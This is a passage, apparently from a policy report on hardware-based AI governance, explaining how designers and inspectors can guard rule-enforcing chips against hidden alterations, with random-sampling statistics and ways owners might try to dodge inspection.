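Designers can also make hidden changes less useful. One way is to run the rules on a reprogrammable chip, whose regular structure makes anomalies easier to spot. The people who install the rules can arrange the same logic in different ways, so a factory can't easily know in advance which part of the chip to sabotage. A second way is to have three processors from different manufacturers vote on each verdict, so that a single compromised processor can't open or close the gate.

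Inspectors can find altered chips by scanning a random sample. If 1% of the chips have been altered, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The sample size needed depends on the share of altered chips and hardly at all on the total number of chips.

| Share altered | Altered chips in a million | Chance that 300 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
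|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 3% | About 30,000 |

Sampling is therefore a good way to detect alterations on the scale needed for a large secret training run, but a poor way to prevent the theft of a model's weights, because one altered chip may be enough to steal them.

These odds assume that an inspector who examines an altered chip will recognise the change. If inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, they will find at least one in 300 samples 78% of the time instead of 95%. If the change is too subtle for their equipment to detect, taking more samples will not help. Auditors could measure the recognition rate by secretly including some chips they have altered themselves.

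The sample also has to be random. Owners can hide altered chips by choosing which chips to present or by reporting the altered ones lost or broken. Inspectors should pick from a complete list of serial numbers and treat every missing chip as possibly altered. Scans at the factory can't detect later changes, so inspectors also need to sample chips in use. Between visits, each enclosure could regularly send a signed message that it is intact, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for protecting secrets, and inspectors could investigate any enclosure whose messages stop.
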